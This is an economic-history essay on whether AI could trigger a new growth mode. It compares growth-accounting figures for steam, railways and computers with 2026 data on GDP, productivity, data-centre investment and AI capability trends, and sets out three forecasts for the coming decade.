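In one hypothetical case, a new growth mode is indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations for the first three years, but four years later the economy is growing four times as fast as before. A contributor to the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* imagined a similar case in which an automated sector doubles every one to two years. The sector would add about 5 percentage points to growth when it made up a tenth of the economy, and 10 points a year or two later. The same contributor doubted that AI would cause such an abrupt change, because automated work and other work depend on each other.

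A sector's effect on total growth depends on its share of spending. If the price of a product halves whenever its quantity doubles, that share never rises. Such a sector could add 1 point a year to growth indefinitely without raising the growth rate any further. Computing's share of American business income has even fallen since 2000. A new growth mode needs a sector whose quantity grows faster than its price falls, for long enough to make it a large part of the economy.

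Hanson warned that fast-growing processes "almost always slow down" as they meet the limits of the whole economy and run short of customers, workers or materials. Very rarely, a process changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it. Rapid growth in a small sector is therefore weak evidence of a new mode.

### Steam, railways and computers

Growth accounting is based on the same multiplication. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied it to steam power in Britain. He multiplied the share of national income that went to the owners of the equipment by the growth of that equipment per worker, then added the savings from making steam power and rail transport more cheaply. His American figures cover information and communications technology (ICT), and the growth rates for ICT equipment in the table are implied by his other figures.

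| Technology | Period | Share of national income | Growth of equipment per worker, % a year | Contribution to labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.1% | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| | 1870–1910 | 2.2% | 3.9 | 0.14 |
| Railways, Britain | 1830–50 | 0.6% | 22.8 | 0.16 |
| | 1850–70 | 2.1% | 5.9 | 0.26 |
| | 1870–1910 | 2.7% | 0.4 | 0.07 |
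| ICT, United States | 1974–90 | 3.3% | 12 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 5.3% | 9 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 6.3% | 16 | 1.79 |

Steam engines and railways together added only 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830, and their contribution peaked at 0.38 points in 1850–70. Crafts puts the lag between James Watt's patent and steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years. The delay was mostly due to cost. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill as much per year in 1830 as in 1800, and water wheels still supplied as much power as steam engines. High-pressure engines then cut the cost by more than half by 1870. Electricity had its main effect on American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened.

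Railways show that a fast-growing sector can be misleading. Railway capital per worker grew by nearly 23% a year for two decades. At that rate it would have grown sixtyfold over the next twenty years, but it only tripled, because Britain had already built its main lines. After 1870 it hardly grew.

Computers contributed more to growth than steam did, and sooner. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) argues that their contribution was already relatively large before 1995, when many economists were puzzled that they could not find it. Part of the difference from steam arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts's figures suggest adds a little under 0.2 points a year. Even the 1.79 points that computers contributed in the late 1990s did not start a new growth mode.

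Growth accounting, whether for steam or AI, measures a technology's part in the growth that happened, but it cannot show how much slower growth would have been without the technology, since investors would have put their money into something else. Crafts left out spillovers, such as factories moving closer together because power and transport were cheaper. He thought these were negligible before 1850 and probably larger afterwards, so including them would make steam's effect look even later.

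### Output and productivity to late 2026

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts American growth at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The bureau's first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4%, just above the average of 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). In that estimate, inventories accounted for most of the improvement on the second quarter. Growth also varies widely from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) gives rates of 0.1%, 4% and 0.2% for three quarters of 2025.

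The construction of data centres has raised output only a little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that came with it. Both figures are gains in the level of output over about two years. They come from extra spending and exclude any productivity gains from the equipment.

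A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. The new estimate is far smaller mainly because firms import most of the equipment, and imports do not add to GDP. Furman assumes 75% of the extra spending goes abroad.

Imported chips do not need to be subtracted when measuring world output, because some country produces them. Data-centre spending above its earlier trend reached 1.3% of American GDP, or about 0.3% of world output, as the United States produces roughly a quarter of the total. That is about 0.15 points of world growth a year since mid-2024. The estimate is too high if the same workers and factories would otherwise have produced something else. World growth has long been about 3% a year, so the buildout alone would be hard to see in the figures.

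Productivity has also changed little. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites growth of roughly 2.5% in American output per hour over the year to early 2026. But total factor productivity (TFP), adjusted for how hard firms were using their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07%. One year of this measure is very noisy, and the gap between the two figures includes any benefit from giving workers more equipment, some of it for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), similarly finds that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

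The buildout may already be meeting the limits Hanson described. Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction fell by 22% over the past year. The five largest American builders of data centres invested more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects them to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Four more doublings would take their annual investment to about $13 trillion, more than a third of American GDP. The doubling has to stop unless AI also produces a large part of the economy's output by then.

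Van Nieuwerburgh projects AI investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or about 29% of a year's GDP in total. Relative to the economy, that would be a bigger boom than American canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecommunications. British railway capital reached 30% of GDP by 1855, and railways added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth at their peak. The size of the investment is not evidence that AI will be far more useful than railways, though it may be.

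### Inputs and capabilities

Measures of AI itself are changing much faster than output. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI). This is slower than the surge of 2023. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold.

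AI computers are inputs, and their effect on output depends on the share of income they earn. By Crafts's method, if they earned 1% of American income and their stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would add about a point a year to productivity growth, more than ICT did before 1995. The income share is therefore much more informative than the doubling time.

The clearest recent acceleration is in a measure of capability called pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then,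 roughly seven times as fast.

There are other explanations for the break. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then gained two years of research progress at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small.

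The slow period before 2026 is also misleading. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, although it was far more capable. Most of that gain came from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not capture gains from these stages. Progress in pretraining has clearly sped up, but progress in overall capability has not necessarily sped up sevenfold, and neither measures economic growth.

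### Three forecasts for the next ten years

The main hypotheses give different predictions about growth, but some of the differences are small.

| | No change | Weak links slow AI's effect | New growth mode begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | About 3% a year | 3% to 4% a year | Passes 5% and keeps rising |
| American TFP growth | About 1% a year | 1% to 2% a year | Far above 2% |
| Share of world spending on what AI and robots produce | Levels off at a few percent | Levels off as AI gets cheaper | Keeps rising beyond 10% |
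| What becomes scarce | Nothing new | People who can do the tasks AI cannot | Energy, land and materials |

Output figures could hardly distinguish the first two hypotheses within a decade. Annual American growth has typically differed from its average by about two percentage points. If the yearly deviations are independent, a ten-year average would typically be off by about 0.6 points (2 divided by the square root of 10). A half-point gain from AI would be smaller than that error, and even a full-point gain would leave room for doubt. Wages and prices may distinguish the hypotheses better, because weak links should make the remaining human work steadily more expensive relative to what machines make.

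The spending share distinguishes a new growth mode from the other two. If AI and robots produced 5% of world output, and that output still doubled every year or two while its share held steady or rose, the weak-links account would be very hard to defend. This sign would appear only a few years before the big rise in total growth. In the example of the sector that doubles every year, the sector's share passes 1% after about four years, and total growth reaches 12% three years later.

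The test is better at detecting a new growth mode than at ruling one out. A share that levels off would count against a new mode in that decade, but the rise could resume once robots learned the remaining tasks.

### What GDP misses

Economists compare a new technology's value with its price, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology. If consumers spent 0.1% of GDP on chatbots, and the value they got for that money tripled each year while statisticians recorded no improvement, official growth would be about 0.2 percentage points too low. GDP may even fall when someone asks a chatbot for advice instead of paying a lawyer.

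Most business use of AI is different, because GDP counts only final goods and services. When a better model helps a design firm, the gain enters GDP if the firm's customers get more for their money and statisticians measure the improvement, which they do fairly well for cars and badly for advice. GDP also leaves out most of the value of new knowledge. Carollo and colleagues mention that AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but the proof will barely affect any national account.

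GDP can also overstate the gains, because it includes spending on replacing worn-out equipment. If chips last five years and a country spends a constant 2% of GDP on them, then after the fifth year it is only replacing old ones. Its stock of chips has stopped growing, but GDP still includes the 2%.

None of these errors could hide a new growth mode in physical production. At 30% growth a year, world output would double in less than three years, and people would see the new houses, vehicles and power stations however statisticians measured software prices. Growth that was mostly digital would be harder to judge. The quantity of AI services could rise a millionfold while spending on them stayed at a few percent of GDP, and economists would disagree about whether a new mode had begun.
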